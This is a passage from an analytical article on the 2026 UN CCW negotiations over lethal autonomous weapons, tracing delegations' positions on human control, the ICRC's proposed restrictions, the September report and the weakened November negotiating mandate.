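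A rule that requires an outcome and leaves the method open suits very different weapons, but it is hard to enforce before an attack. Inspectors can check whether a drone has a time limit or a working abort command, but they cannot establish in advance that its next strike will be lawful, because that depends on where a commander sends it and what it encounters there.

Pakistan's delegate gave the best explanation of why Ireland's sentence mattered. Under the chair's wording, a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. "Care is a standard of conduct", the delegate said, whereas capacity is an ability to act. For example, someone who checks a valley thoroughly before launching a drone that nobody can recall has shown care but has no capacity to restrain the drone after launch.

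Bangladesh's delegate did not address the air-defence example but warned that indirect control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". Nigeria's delegate also wanted to exclude nominal control. Sri Lanka's delegate made the strongest objection, calling the word "indirect" a legal loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision. Taken literally, this position would rule out CAPTOR and might rule out the ship's gun. However, the delegate accepted that real operations raise practical difficulties and welcomed a compromise.

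The United States accepted a limited role for live intervention. Its delegate proposed that, where feasible, armed forces should take measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or monitor the weapon and intervene in some other way. The proposal partly responded to Ireland's concern about long gaps between a human judgement and the weapon's effects. The delegate considered three other measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm.

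How much the American proposal would require depends on when someone judges feasibility. Recalling a drone built without a radio is never feasible, so designers could avoid the duty by leaving the radio out. The rule would be much more useful if states also had to consider, before building a weapon, whether they could give it a radio link.

The American delegate also wanted to remove the phrase "in a timely manner" from the measure on deactivation. A state would instead neutralise a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served the military purpose it was activated for. That wording is based on the convention's protocol on mines. It would cover a minefield after a war, but not a drone that was still useful against tanks when families entered its search area.

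### Control over effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and attends the talks as an observer, took a position between these camps. In its view, existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Its delegate said that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself.

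This allows for Singapore's air-defence system without approving every carefully programmed weapon. If a gun fires only at fast objects approaching a ship on the open sea, its crew have a good idea of what it will hit. A drone that attacks anything resembling a lorry in a town may have equally precise instructions, but its users know much less about the consequences.

The ICRC also wants rules that go beyond existing law. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions:

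- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering.
- A restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. An army might use a civilian bus to carry troops, for example, but the bus could be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it.

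The ban would have prohibited the test near Bakhmut, if the manufacturer's account of it is right. The restriction would have prohibited a drone from looking for propane tanks at petrol stations, even if an army sometimes bought fuel there. The restriction would also have a military disadvantage, because autonomous weapons could not attack the ordinary lorries that armies use to move ammunition. A person could still select such a lorry and send a drone with terminal guidance, as Ukrainian crews do. The disadvantage seems acceptable, because deciding whether an ordinary lorry is a military target is the kind of judgement current software is least suited to make.

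The ICRC's working paper noted that an earlier draft had contained the second restriction and that the July draft no longer did.

### Arguing over the list

Delegates also disagreed about whether states would have to take the listed measures. Belgium, Bangladesh and the ICRC wanted them to be mandatory. Israel proposed that measures of control "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list, and Australia would not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording as a clever compromise because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

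The ICRC pointed out that the measures were already very general and set no maximum area or time, so I think the case for leaving them optional is weak. A ship's crew can meet an obligation to limit a gun's area, duration and targets without delaying its fire, because they set the limits beforehand. Making the limits optional would mainly benefit users of weapons that travel far or search for a long time, which are the weapons that most need limits.

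Whether to limit the number of engagements is harder to settle. Denmark's delegate welcomed the chair's removal of this limit from the draft, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway said that requiring some kind of reauthorisation after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with what its commander intended. A low limit could be fatal for a base under attack by 25 drones, but the draft had never specified a number, so the base's commander could have allowed 50 engagements and a commander in the valley only one.

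China's delegate called human control a core element but expressed concern about the limits on scale, duration and area. China wanted to keep only the reference to types of target. Belgium's delegate pointed out that the draft measure on changes to the mission would let any human authorise a substantial change, including somebody at the manufacturer. Belgium wanted whoever authorised the change to be operating the weapon.

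### The report of 4 September

On 4 September, the last scheduled day, the chair stated for the record how delegations should read the definition. According to the United Nations transcript, it depends on the words "is capable of", not on the purpose a system was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function.

A definition based on function might have excluded systems built to stop incoming missiles, which would have removed Singapore's difficulty with the Irish sentence. But it would also have let a state exempt a weapon by describing it as defensive. A definition based on capability covers interceptor drones whether they guard a base or hunt other drones far away, so the rules on use have to provide any allowance for urgent defence. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, whether a system needs senior review depends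 on its intended use.

The chair also distinguished specific groups of targets, which people have chosen, from general classes of targets, much as the Pentagon did in 2023. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a class falls within the definition.

The group adopted its report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus that night. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption to 4 September, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The chair had suggested that delegates "stop the clock", which probably explains the difference.

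A few days later the chair presented the result to diplomats preparing the November conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, with measures for exercising them. The December draft had put human judgement first and referred more broadly to international law. The later phrase "applicable in armed conflict" matches wording that the United States had suggested on 1 September and that several other states had said they could accept.

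The adopted text seems to keep, in some form, the measure against a weapon changing its own mission, which was paragraph 7C in the December draft. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Ireland's proposal had also stated that it did not require constant direct control. Neither the chair's summary nor Türkiye's statement mentions a capacity to give effect to human judgement, the part of Ireland's proposal that Singapore, Finland and Israel had opposed.

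Austria's delegate told the same preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations. A few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". Austria still considered it a solid basis for negotiating a treaty, but Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

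### The November conference

Support for negotiations grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 42 states ready to negotiate from the draft in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later. In October 2026, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027.

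The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had raised the same issue in August, when its delegate warned that accusations against states by non-governmental groups would reopen the question of how the expert group worked.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate then shrank:

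1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
4. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
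5. At about 2 a.m., delegates were looking at a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites The Guardian. The conference adopted a mandate for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

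Løvold, who writes for an organisation that campaigns for international law on weapons, blames both Russia and the United States. But Løvold writes that the last objection came from Russia, whose delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) also reports, in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States had helped to weaken the text earlier in the week, and it is unclear whether it would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had dropped its objection.

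Their reasons overlapped. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In September, Russia's delegate had said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should decide on the forms of human control. Letting each state decide would make an international rule on human control ineffective, because a state could replace any form of control it found inconvenient with another.

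The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, and the new mandate goes slightly beyond the group's previous task of formulating "elements". But decisions still require consensus, so Russia or any other member can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well.

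Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. States negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions that way. According to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, cited by Jurist, 98 states support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. Those states could adopt Ireland's sentence, with Norway's explanation of it, even if others objected. The new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States have joined neither of the earlier two.
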